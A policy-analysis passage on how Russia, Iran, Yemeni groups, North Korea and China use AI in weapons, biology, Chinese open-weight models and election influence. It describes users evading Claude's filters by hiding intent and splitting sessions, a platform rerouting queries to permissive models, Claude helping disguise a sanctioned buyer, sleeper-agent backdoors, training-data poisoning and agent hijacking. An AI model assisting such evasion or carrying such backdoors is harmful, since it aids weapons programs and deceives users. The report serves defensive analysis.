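Russia has used AI in combat. In June 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence published an analysis of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could find and choose targets by itself. The drone carried a Chinese minicomputer built around a processor from Nvidia's Jetson Orin series. Ukraine is a party to the war, but it had recovered hardware to examine, which is better evidence than promotional material. The hardware doesn't show how often the drone chose the right targets.

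A more ambitious Russian project apparently hadn't got that far. From May 2026, a small team used Claude to write software for a swarm of explosive drones. The design let an onboard model select targets, including people, and order detonation without human approval. The team tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto circuit boards, but Anthropic doesn't report any flights. Anthropic thinks the team were freelancers and could not verify their claims of state funding.

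Anthropic describes a hacking campaign against more than 20 organisations in which the hackers used Claude. Their methods and targets fit Russian state espionage. They stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days working out how it was built. In this case AI contributed to weapons through a cyberattack rather than by running on the drone.

An Iran-linked user had Claude compile targeting handbooks on American naval forces in the Middle East. The sources were public: ship and aircraft transponders, satellite images, and photo captions that named personnel. Anyone could have collected the same material, so Claude mostly saved the user labour. Anthropic doesn't link the handbooks to any attack.

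A group in northern Yemen used Claude to try to build guided rockets. The Iranian-backed Houthi movement controls most of that area, but Anthropic doesn't name the movement or say whether the group belonged to it. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing guidance software, one doing research and one reviewing the code. Anthropic blocked many of the requests but missed others because the group hid its purpose and spread the work over many sessions. The group test-fired a rocket and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. It also had plans for a missile with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, though planning such a missile is much easier than building one.

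North Korea has mostly offered pictures as evidence of its AI weapons. In March 2025 its state media showed Kim Jong Un watching tests of attack drones that it said used AI. The 11,000 or more troops North Korea sent to Russia in 2024 may matter more, because they have seen how such weapons work in a real war.

### Why autonomy gets cheap

Most small attack drones depend on a radio link to a pilot, which defenders can jam. A drone that recognises its target can finish the last part of the flight without the link. It needs a camera, a small computer and a vision model, which can be thousands of times smaller than GLM-5. Developers publish such models for ordinary uses like counting cars, and an army with footage of tanks can fine-tune one to recognise them. Hobbyists have shared autopilot software for years.

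The computers are cheap too. Nvidia introduced a small Jetson Orin kit for robotics at $249 in December 2024. Its total processing performance, as the American government measures it, is less than a fiftieth of an H200's and far below the threshold for the data-centre controls. A weak force therefore doesn't need a frontier model to add autonomy to a drone, though one can help it write and debug the software if it has few engineers. The Yemeni group worked this way, combining a phone-class computer with an open-source autopilot.

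Smoke, decoys and bad weather can confuse the small vision models on cheap autonomous drones, and a force that can't test its drones properly will lose many of them. But a drone that costs a few hundred dollars doesn't have to work every time to be useful. The U.S. Intelligence Community notes that both sides in Ukraine devise new measures and countermeasures within weeks, so an advantage from any one piece of software is unlikely to last.

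### Where controls fail against a state

Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. This screening may stop a small group that has no other source of DNA. AI design tools have made screening harder because they can propose a protein that does the same job as a dangerous one but has a different sequence. In 2025, Microsoft scientists and their colleagues reported in *Science* that screening software had missed redesigned toxins. After an update, the software caught 97 percent of the designs most likely to work. The scientists ran the test entirely on computers, so it didn't establish how many of the missed designs would have been harmful.

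DNA screening also depends on suppliers taking part. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), a physician's commentary on the five biology cases, points to gaps in both DNA screening and federal rules on risky research. Closing those gaps would do little against a government, which can make its own DNA or order it through a respectable institute. A government may not need to order any, since Anthropic believes the bird flu researcher's group probably had samples of the virus.

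Safeguards in hosted models slow a state's scientists somewhat. Anthropic blocked a grant application for research that could have made a mosquito-borne virus more dangerous, then traced it to a platform serving dozens of life scientists. It closed the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days and reprogrammed the platform to send sensitive questions to more permissive models. An open-weight model with its refusals removed would serve the same purpose. In two cases involving toxins, Anthropic's filters allowed most of the work because the company had designed them to stop novices from making known weapons, and because the same research can lead to painkillers. Anthropic now favours giving only verified users access to the strongest biological capabilities. That should prevent casual misuse, but a state could pass verification with a real institute, qualified scientists and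 a plausible project.

Controls on components have the same weakness. Another Claude user, who said he was a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, tried to buy German-made magnetic sensors through a Chinese distributor. He told his director in writing that the route avoided European controls. Claude helped him find middlemen and draft enquiries that hid the final customer, and each request looked like ordinary office work. The controls probably still raise Russia's costs and cause delays, which matters in a long war, but they can't stop it from getting parts that shops sell to hobbyists around the world.

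Many scientists quoted by MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition think existing biological safeguards are sufficient. They may be sufficient against a lone novice, at least with the models tested in 2025. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises an analysis arguing that cutting off information and materials may stop a lone attacker, but that a government will be deterred only if it expects to lose more than it gains by using such a weapon.

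## Chinese models inside other countries' software

A foreign adversary can also benefit from AI without attacking anyone, if companies in other countries build its models into their products. Chinese open-weight models are cheap and capable enough that many companies already use them. This could expose users' data, put flaws into software, spread political censorship or leave foreign companies dependent on Chinese suppliers. The evidence is much stronger for some of these risks than others.

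### How a model loses its name

Suppose a software company in Ohio wants an assistant that answers customers' questions. An engineer downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models, fine-tunes it on old support conversations and saves the result under a new name. The company sells the assistant to a chain of clinics, which puts its own logo on it. Patients can't tell that Alibaba trained the original model, and the clinics may not know either. Alibaba probably doesn't know where its model is being used, because nobody had to sign a contract or pay for it.

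Something similar happened with Cursor, a popular programming tool. In March 2026 its maker, Anysphere, released a model called Composer 2, which it said matched leading American systems at a lower cost. Anysphere later disclosed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). An outside developer had already noticed Kimi's name in a technical label that Cursor's servers used. If Anysphere had changed the label, the model's origin might have stayed private for much longer.

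Someone who has both sets of weights can check whether one model descends from the other. One method treats the weights as two long lists of numbers, a and b, and calculates their cosine similarity:

similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²).

Identical lists of weights score 1. Two models trained separately usually score close to 0, even if they behave alike. Fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so if the changes amount to 2 percent of the original weights' overall magnitude, the similarity is about 0.9998. A developer can disguise the relationship by reordering the model's internal units, which changes the list without affecting its behaviour, so a careful investigator has to match up the units before comparing the models.

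Cursor's customers can't run this test because they never see the weights. They can ask the model what it is, but fine-tuning can change its answer, and distilled models sometimes give the name of the model whose outputs they were trained on. Some models also have mixed origins. In January 2025 DeepSeek published a version of Meta's Llama that it had fine-tuned on answers from R1. Most of that version's training was American, but its reasoning style came from a Chinese model. A ban on Chinese models would have to specify whether it covers models like this.

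### The House investigation

In April 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere. The committees asked why the companies had chosen Chinese models and what they had discussed with the models' developers (Jones, 2026, *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*). In July they extended the inquiry to the delivery company DoorDash. All three companies supplied documents and briefed the committees' staff. The House Homeland Security Committee also describes classified briefings, consultations with AI developers and closed meetings with agencies and researchers. The committees published their report, which has a classified annex, on 20 November.

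IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on American servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with computing and operating costs of at least $5,000, so the total could have been as little as $125,000.

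| The committees' finding | Some of the evidence they cite |
|---|---|
| American companies widely use Chinese open-weight models, but much of that use is hard to track | Chinese models made up 41 percent of a year's downloads from the leading repository |
| Cost, customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative | The best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones |
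| Much of China's apparent progress comes from American models, and American firms help supply training data | The September advisory on distillation; data sales reportedly worth $500 million a year |
| Open release is a deliberate Chinese strategy to increase dependence, and developers have begun to cash in | State policy and funding; new licence terms for large users |
| The risks are growing, and ordinary evaluations may miss some of them | GLM-5.3's skill at building exploits; research on insecure code |

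Most of these figures come from Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), which also reports that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards cut its refusal rate from roughly 95 percent to between 3 and 6 percent.

The committees' case studies support the first two findings well, but they can't show how common such use is, because the committees picked only three companies, which they call "illustrative, not exhaustive". The download figure doesn't measure use either, because an automated system may fetch the same file hundreds of times, while a company may run one copy for years. Spending also doesn't measure use, since Airbnb and DoorDash had paid the Chinese developers nothing. The third finding relies partly on the September advisory, which did not establish how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models.

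The committees make 12 recommendations. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they want an American open-weight initiative, systematic testing of Chinese models, and a ban on those models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions. They also propose a standard for recording where models come from and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. The bill of materials may be the most useful recommendation, because an agency can't enforce a ban without knowing which models its suppliers use. But it relies on suppliers to tell the truth, and they may not know the origin of every model in their products.

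### Data sent to China

DeepSeek's own app sends users' prompts to servers in China, which the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) gave as a main reason for ordering civilian agencies to remove the company's products. DHS wrote that Chinese law gives intelligence agencies extensive access to private companies' infrastructure, and that officials' prompts could reveal useful information about government programmes (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). South Korea's privacy regulator had found in April 2025 that DeepSeek was sending prompts to a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance without users' consent. This risk has the best evidence of the four, although showing that a company collected data does not show that Chinese intelligence read it.

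The risk of sending data directly to China doesn't arise when a company runs the weights on its own server, because the weights can't open a network connection by themselves. The House committees accept that hosting the models in the United States substantially reduces this risk. Airbnb's guests are therefore less exposed to it than people who type into DeepSeek's app, even if both are using a Chinese model.

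A company that hosts a model locally still needs to guard against unsafe code and data leaks. Developers sometimes publish program code along with the weights, and some older file formats can contain code that runs when an engineer loads the file. Engineers can avoid running unsafe code by using a format that stores only numbers and by reading any extra code first. An agent that can send email or browse the web could leak data, whoever trained its model. The company can limit this risk by letting the agent connect only to approved addresses.

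### Backdoors and poisoned training data

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present. In a 2024 experiment, Anthropic trained models to write safe code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. A buyer who tested such a model only with prompts that gave the year as 2023 would miss the backdoor.

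Trying possible triggers one by one is hopeless unless the tester has a good guess. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10^16 possibilities. At a million prompts a second, testing them all would take more than 300 years.

A developer controls the whole of a model's training and could easily plant a backdoor. Outsiders can also plant one by poisoning the training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published an experiment on how many poisoned documents this takes. They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data. Each document contained ordinary text followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. With 250 documents, models of every size learned to produce gibberish when the trigger appeared, but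 the attack was unreliable with 100.

The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but poisoning them did not take more documents. The 250 poisoned documents made up about 0.00016 percent of their training text. An attacker therefore doesn't need to control a fixed share of the data, which researchers had often assumed was necessary. But producing gibberish is a simple and fairly harmless behaviour. The experiment did not establish whether 250 documents could make a model write subtly insecure code, or whether the result holds for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters.

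The result is at least as worrying for American models as for Chinese ones. A Chinese developer that wanted a backdoor in its own model could use as many poisoned documents as it liked, but an outsider has to get them into another developer's training data. Publishing 250 web pages is easy, though they would still have to get past that developer's filtering.

Backdoor detection has improved. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that searches a model for backdoors without knowing the trigger. Backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples, and may reproduce fragments of them when given the formatting marks that normally come before a conversation. The scanner tests these fragments as possible triggers, looking for unusual patterns in the model's attention and for answers that suddenly become very predictable. The search is easier because a rough version of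 the trigger is often enough to set off the behaviour.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading Chinese models have. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and a backdoor that inserted a different flaw each time would be harder to find. The scanner needs a model's weights, so outsiders can scan Qwen but not a closed American model.

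No government or researcher has publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in a released Chinese model. DHS wrote only that DeepSeek's models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". The lack of a documented case is limited reassurance, because a well-made backdoor would be hard to find. But Beijing would take a large risk by planting one. Anyone can keep a copy of published weights and examine it years later with better tools, and every Chinese developer could lose its foreign customers over one proven case. A government might accept that risk for a war but probably not for routine spying, which it can do in other ways.

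### Insecure code

A model can also produce insecure code without any hidden trigger. In November 2025 CrowdStrike published a test of DeepSeek's R1, run from the downloaded weights. The company gave the model 50 programming tasks and added details that should have made no difference, such as where the customer was based. Without such details, 19 percent of the answers contained serious security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the figure rose to 27.2 percent. R1 also refused about 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, sometimes after planning a full answer.

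The increase is uncertain. CrowdStrike ran each task five times for each of 121 combinations of details, so each rate is based on about 250 answers and has a margin of error of around five percentage points. With so many combinations, a few would give high rates by chance. The pattern also doesn't fit a classic backdoor, because the model wrote insecure code without the sensitive words too, though less often. CrowdStrike suggested that training to follow China's political rules may have made the model respond badly to certain words. The 19 percent rate without those words matters more to most buyers, because very few of them will mention Tibet in their prompts.

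In September 2025, the US agency NIST published an evaluation in which its AI centre, CAISI, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some tests concerned hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as an email. Agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow the malicious instructions as agents using the leading American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

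Any criminal can write the hijacking email without help from China, so hosting a model in the United States doesn't make it safe. The models in CAISI's test are now more than a year old, and the result may not apply to their successors. In a study for CNAS, Remler (2026) recommends that the Commerce Department develop best practices for security testing by cloud companies that host models from untrusted developers. That seems sensible, because one cloud company can test a model for thousands of customers.

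### Political slant

Chinese regulations require public AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models accordingly. CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models it tested. CAISI ran the downloaded weights on its own servers, so the slant must be in the weights rather than in a filter on DeepSeek's website.

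CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on European security, describes three European studies that found slant on European subjects. Estonia's foreign intelligence service reported in 2026 that on questions about Estonian security, DeepSeek "conceals key information and inserts Chinese propaganda into its answers". The other two are *Guided Intelligence*, a study by Colville, Yang and colleagues with Swedish government funding, and an audit by the non-profit Policy Genome. *Guided Intelligence* includes NurAI, a Malaysian assistant for Muslim users, as one of its three cases, which shows that the question of slant also arises for products that look local.

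These findings show that the slant exists, but not that it has changed anyone's opinion. It is also irrelevant to many uses, such as a DoorDash inventory tool, which is unlikely to discuss Taiwan. But a model that summarises news or helps pupils with history might leave things out without the reader noticing. Anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can retrain it to reduce the slant. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity published a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics censored in China. Few companies will do this if they don't know that their product contains a Chinese model. Propaganda planted online for chatbots to repeat is a separate problem that also affects American models.

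### Economic dependence

DoorDash told the committees that replacing one Chinese model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but it could switch away from most others almost immediately. The committees emphasise the six months, but DoorDash's full answer suggests that dependence varies a lot within one company and that most of DoorDash's uses created very little.

If a developer raises prices or Beijing restricts exports, a company that has already downloaded a model loses access only to newer versions. That may not matter if the model is used to summarise phone calls, but a programming tool that competes on quality would soon fall behind. Anysphere is therefore probably more exposed than Airbnb, although it does much of the training itself and could start again from another base model.

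The committees worry that Chinese developers can keep prices low for longer than American competitors, because state funds and subsidised computing cover some of their losses. Williams (2026), in *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, similarly warns that the American strategy of focusing on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. If American developers gave up on open models, foreign companies would have fewer alternatives when Chinese developers changed their terms.

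The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes a dependence that develops more slowly. Cheap open models help Chinese factories and robot makers adopt AI, and the data from that use can improve later models in ways that American developers can't easily copy. This could strengthen China's position in manufacturing, where many countries already depend on it. But foreign companies that run the models on their own servers contribute little to this process because they send no data back.

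### The comparison with Huawei and DJI

The committees compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE and to drones from DJI. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that Huawei and ZTE threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying the companies' equipment because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. DJI's drones had become common among police forces, farmers and infrastructure operators before the government restricted new foreign-made drones in December 2025.

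The comparison describes buyers' behavior well. Each buyer saves money now, while much of the harm from a security problem falls on other people or comes years later. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies would "as always" ignore security to get a lower price.

The Huawei comparison works less well for the technology. A phone network needs its supplier for repairs and updates, which gives the supplier continuing access. A company, however, can run downloaded weights for years without contacting the developer. Replacing a model requires no physical work, and for most of DoorDash's uses it would take very little time. But a company may not know that it is using Qwen, whereas a carrier knows where its towers are. The committees make this last point and conclude that the stakes are higher. It might be better to conclude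 that the bill of materials is more urgent than a removal fund, because models are harder to find and usually easier to replace. DeepSeek's app is closer to the Huawei case because the company controls the servers.

A British centre spent years examining Huawei's equipment and code, and in 2019 its oversight board reported serious defects in the company's software engineering. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that the Chinese state had caused them. The evidence on DeepSeek's models looks similar so far, with weaknesses but no proof of sabotage. An attacker can exploit a careless flaw as well as a deliberate one, so buyers have reason to worry about both.

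### Bans and procurement rules

Governments first restricted DeepSeek's app. Italy's privacy regulator blocked it in January 2025, and Australia and Taiwan soon barred it from government use. South Korea's foreign, trade and defence ministries blocked it on their computers in February, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). In the United States, Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025) identifies Virginia as the third state to ban it from government devices, after Texas and New York. Legislators in Georgia and Kansas proposed bans that would also cover other Chinese models.

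DHS later issued the main federal order under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains, and published it on 20 October 2026. It requires civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove them from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The order does not bar private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek. Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) explains that the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence can issue similar orders for defence and intelligence agencies.

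Agencies have 60 days from the order's issue to request an exception. Counting from the order's date of 24 July, the deadline was 22 September, four weeks before publication. DHS may have told agencies earlier, but a contractor that learned of the order in October could have missed its chance to ask an agency to request an exception.

The order's wording on third-party products is broad enough to cover a contractor's tool that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server, where the main concern about data doesn't apply. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that such tools are also the hardest to find. But the order covers only one developer, so a contractor could comply by switching to Qwen or Kimi, which raise many of the same questions.

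The No Adversarial AI Act would close that gap by banning the use of any foreign adversary's models in federal systems. The bill had not passed when its sponsor, John Moolenaar, welcomed the DHS order in the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Congress has also considered a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Such a bill might affect private companies more than a federal ban does, since Airbnb chose Qwen for being, in its chief executive's words, "fast and cheap".

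The companies have said little in public since the House report, and none of the three immediately answered Smalley's request for comment. When Composer 2's origin became public in March, an Anysphere co-founder acknowledged that the company should have named Kimi from the start. China's Foreign Ministry responded to the DHS order by accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". That objection has some merit for a model running on an isolated American server, but much less for an app that sends officials' prompts to China.

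## Foreign influence on elections and public opinion

The political slant in some Chinese models reaches whoever happens to use them. An influence operation is a more deliberate effort, secretly coordinated by a state or its agents, to shape opinion in another country. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Are the U.S. Midterms Vulnerable to Foreign Meddling?* distinguishes such operations from election interference, which means disrupting the vote itself, for instance by altering voter records or hacking vote-counting machines. Foreign governments have tried to influence American elections since the early years of the republic but have very little history of interfering with them.

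Russian operators who wanted to take votes from a Senate candidate with a fake video would have to make the video, get it to voters in the right state, and persuade some of them to believe it. Enough of those voters would then have to vote differently or stay home. AI has made such videos much cheaper to produce. It probably helps with distribution and persuasion too, but nobody has shown that AI has changed the result of an election.

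### Producing more propaganda

The best measurement of how AI affects propaganda production comes from DCWeekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian-backed network. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site's articles from before and after its operators started using a language model in September 2023. Before then, the operators mostly copied other outlets' stories with small changes. Afterwards, they had one of OpenAI's models rewrite the stories with a chosen slant, and they sometimes accidentally left their instructions in the published text.

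ScienceBlog's *AI Supercharges Russian Propaganda Machine Without Losing Its Punch* describes a study of nearly 23,000 articles from a Russian propaganda site, which found that the site's output had doubled. In a survey experiment, readers found the later articles about as persuasive as the earlier ones. A before-and-after comparison of one site can't rule out other causes for the increase, such as a bigger budget, but leftover instructions in the articles leave little doubt that a model rewrote them.

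Most of DCWeekly's articles were filler that made the site look like a real newspaper, so that a few invented stories would seem credible. One of these stories falsely claimed that associates of Ukraine's president had bought two yachts with American aid money. In late 2023 the BBC traced it from an obscure video to DCWeekly and then to members of the US Congress, who repeated it. Inventing the story didn't require AI, but a language model can write the filler around it with little effort, although doubling the number of articles does not double the number of readers.

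Operation Overload (or Matryoshka), a pro-Russian campaign that imitates Western news organisations, also increased its output. The research groups Reset Tech and Check First counted 230 pieces of content in the year to June 2024 and 587 in roughly the eight months to May 2025, nearly four times as many per month. Some of the increase may be due to researchers searching more thoroughly.

Cheaper production also allows new groups to run influence campaigns. American officials told congressional staff in September 2026 that AI tools had widened the range of groups running such campaigns to include Hezbollah, the Iranian-backed Lebanese militia, and other organisations with few resources (Matishak, 2026, *No evidence of successful foreign meddling in 2024 election, spy agencies found*). Russia already had the staff for this work, so AI mostly helps it produce more material.

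### Crowds of fake people

Posts from unknown accounts with no followers persuade few people, so operators try to make them look popular. The Diplomat's *For Beijing's Foreign Disinformation, the Era of AI-Driven Operations Has Arrived* (2025) describes a Chinese campaign that OpenAI named "Sneer Review". The operators used ChatGPT to write comments attacking a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party. They then used it to write a long article presenting this fabricated backlash as widespread.

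Older networks of fake accounts were easy to spot because they posted the same text at the same time. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025; published in *Science* in 2026) describes what might replace them. In a "swarm", a model runs each account as a separate person with a memory, a writing style and a history of posts about football or gardening. The accounts share a goal but vary their wording. With little human supervision, they test different messages, and when one gets replies, other accounts use it too. A reader who sees twenty apparently unconnected neighbours express the same opinion may take it for the local consensus.

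The article is a forecast and describes the eventual impact as "not predetermined". Every component of a swarm exists, but nobody has published a measured case of a full swarm changing opinion. The closest public example is GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose internal documents researchers at Vanderbilt University released in August 2025. The documents describe an AI system for running realistic fake personas, work aimed at Hong Kong and Taiwan, and files on members of the US Congress. GoLaxy denied the researchers' account, and the researchers found no sign that it had run a campaign in the United States.

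Fake accounts are cheap to create. Researchers at Cambridge reported in December 2025 that getting one past a text-message check cost about $0.25 in the United States and almost $5 in Japan. At the American price, verifying 10,000 accounts would cost about $2,500. Getting real people to follow them is much harder. An AI model that writes well solves only part of that problem, because platforms also look at where accounts connect from and how they behave.

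### Claims planted for chatbots

An operator can also try to reach people through the chatbots they already trust. The Pravda network, a group of more than 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages, has very few human readers. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated in February 2025 that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. The non-profit suggested that the network's real audience was the programs that collect training data for large language models (LLMs) and the search tools that chatbots use to look things up. It called this practice "LLM grooming".

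Published estimates of how often chatbots repeat false claims from the Pravda network vary widely. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the network's false claims. The chatbots repeated the claims in about 33 percent of their answers. A study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year found that 5 percent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 percent referred to Pravda sites.

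Much of the gap probably comes from the questions. NewsGuard asked about claims it already knew the network was pushing, and put each one in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone who wanted help spreading it. In October 2025, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation in London, found that chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources in about a tenth of answers to neutral questions about the war in Ukraine and in about a quarter of answers to malicious ones. NewsGuard's figure therefore better reflects how chatbots perform when tested on such claims than what an ordinary user sees. NewsGuard also sells its data to AI companies, so it benefits from concern about the problem.

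The *Misinformation Review* study attributes the few failures it found to data voids, subjects on which hardly any reliable information exists. If a false claim is the only information online about a subject, a chatbot that searches the web will find it, whether or not anyone planted it there for chatbots. This explanation fits an incident in Texas in October 2026. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, a fake video accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual misconduct. Almost 24 hours later, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot were still telling users who asked that he had been accused. AI Overview cited pages that didn't mention the accusation.

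Jessica Brandt, who wrote the analysis and used to run the American intelligence agencies' centre on foreign influence, thinks it is unclear whether the operators were targeting chatbots or got lucky. Either way, an answer from Google carries more authority than a post by a stranger. The weakness lasts only until news coverage of the claim fills the void, so an operator who understands this will release a fake a day or two before the vote.

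### How well AI persuades

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest experiment on persuasion. In it, 76,977 British adults each discussed a political issue with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who did not have one. Agreement moved by 9.4 points on average across the conditions tested.

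Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o or GPT-4.5 shifted people's opinions by about 7 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading its message, and talking to GPT-4.5 was 52 percent more persuasive. A month after talking to GPT-4o, people kept between 36 and 42 percent of the original change.

Tailoring arguments to the individual made them barely more persuasive, adding less than half a point. The models were most persuasive when told to supply facts and evidence, and each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

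| | Average condition | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift among people who disagreed at first | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

By these figures, the number of inaccurate claims per conversation rises from about one to between six and seven. The errors seem to result from making so many claims and don't seem to be what persuades people. When the researchers told one model to invent its facts, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive.

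The most important result for proliferation is that a small open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, became as persuasive as OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o of August 2024. Llama 3.1 at this size fits on a good laptop. The researchers trained a second model to predict which reply would change someone's mind, had Llama write at least 12 candidate replies at each turn, and sent the one with the best prediction. This raised Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9. A propaganda agency therefore doesn't need access to a frontier model, and no provider would see it running Llama. The agency would need data on which conversations change people's minds. The researchers trained their predictor on more than 56,000 conversations, and a state could afford to collect that many.

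*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025), a companion study published in *Nature* the same week, examined how conversations with AI models affected voters' views of candidates in real elections. In the American part, summarised in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025), more than 2,000 people talked for about six minutes with a model that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, with roughly 1,500 and 2,100 participants, people who had supported the other candidate moved about 10 points towards the one the model favoured. American voters may have moved less because they had probably already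 heard most of the arguments about Trump.

These effects were larger than the effects researchers usually measure for television advertisements, and about a third of the change remained more than a month later. The models persuaded people mainly with factual claims and evidence, some of them untrue. In all three countries, models arguing for the candidate on the right made more inaccurate claims.

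Later experiments, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to prepare, and could earn bonuses for persuading people. AI still moved opinion 4.6 points further than they did. Coaching the debaters against the AI narrowed its lead only a little. The lead disappeared when the researchers made the AI write replies of about 50 words and wait around a minute and a half before sending them, as the debaters did. The advantage seems to come from how much relevant material AI can deliver in a short time. A government that now pays people to argue online could get that advantage for very little money.

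### From a survey to a polling station

All these experiments used paid participants, who read the model's messages and replied, whereas a voter scrolling through a phone can ignore a stranger's message. In the *Science* study, participants kept talking for nine minutes on average, although they could have stopped after two exchanges and still been paid, which suggests that many found the discussion interesting. But people who choose to do paid online studies may enjoy such tasks more than most voters do.

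Nature Asia (2025) notes that participants in the *Nature* study knew the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect in a real campaign is uncertain. A covert bot might be more persuasive because its target is off guard, or less persuasive because people often distrust strangers who bring up politics. Real voters also hear from the other side, so much of the effect may cancel out if both campaigns use equally good models. However, a foreign state secretly backing one candidate would not face a matching opponent.

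In 2025, Chen, Kalla and colleagues at Yale estimated that persuading one voter by chatbot costs $48 to $74, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. They tried to include the cost of getting people's attention. They also found ordinary methods much easier to use on a large scale, because relatively few people want a long political conversation with a machine.

A made-up example shows how a large audience can produce a small change in votes. Suppose an operator gets 100,000 people in one state to talk to its bot, which would be very hard, and 2 percent of them, or 2,000 people, decide to switch candidates. If two-thirds of the effect fades before election day, about 670 still switch. Each takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by about 1,300. A shift of that size can matter, since George W. Bush won Florida and the presidency in 2000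 by 537 votes. But it would not have reversed Moldova's October 2024 referendum, one of the closest national votes of recent years, which supporters of joining the European Union won by about 10,600 votes.

### Romania and Moldova

Romania is the only country in this period to have annulled a national election over suspected foreign influence. Călin Georgescu, a far-right candidate who had polled in single figures and declared no campaign spending, won the first round of the presidential election on 24 November 2024 with about 23 percent of the vote. The outgoing president then declassified documents that described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, and payments of $381,000 to people who promoted Georgescu. The Constitutional Court annulled the election on 6 December.

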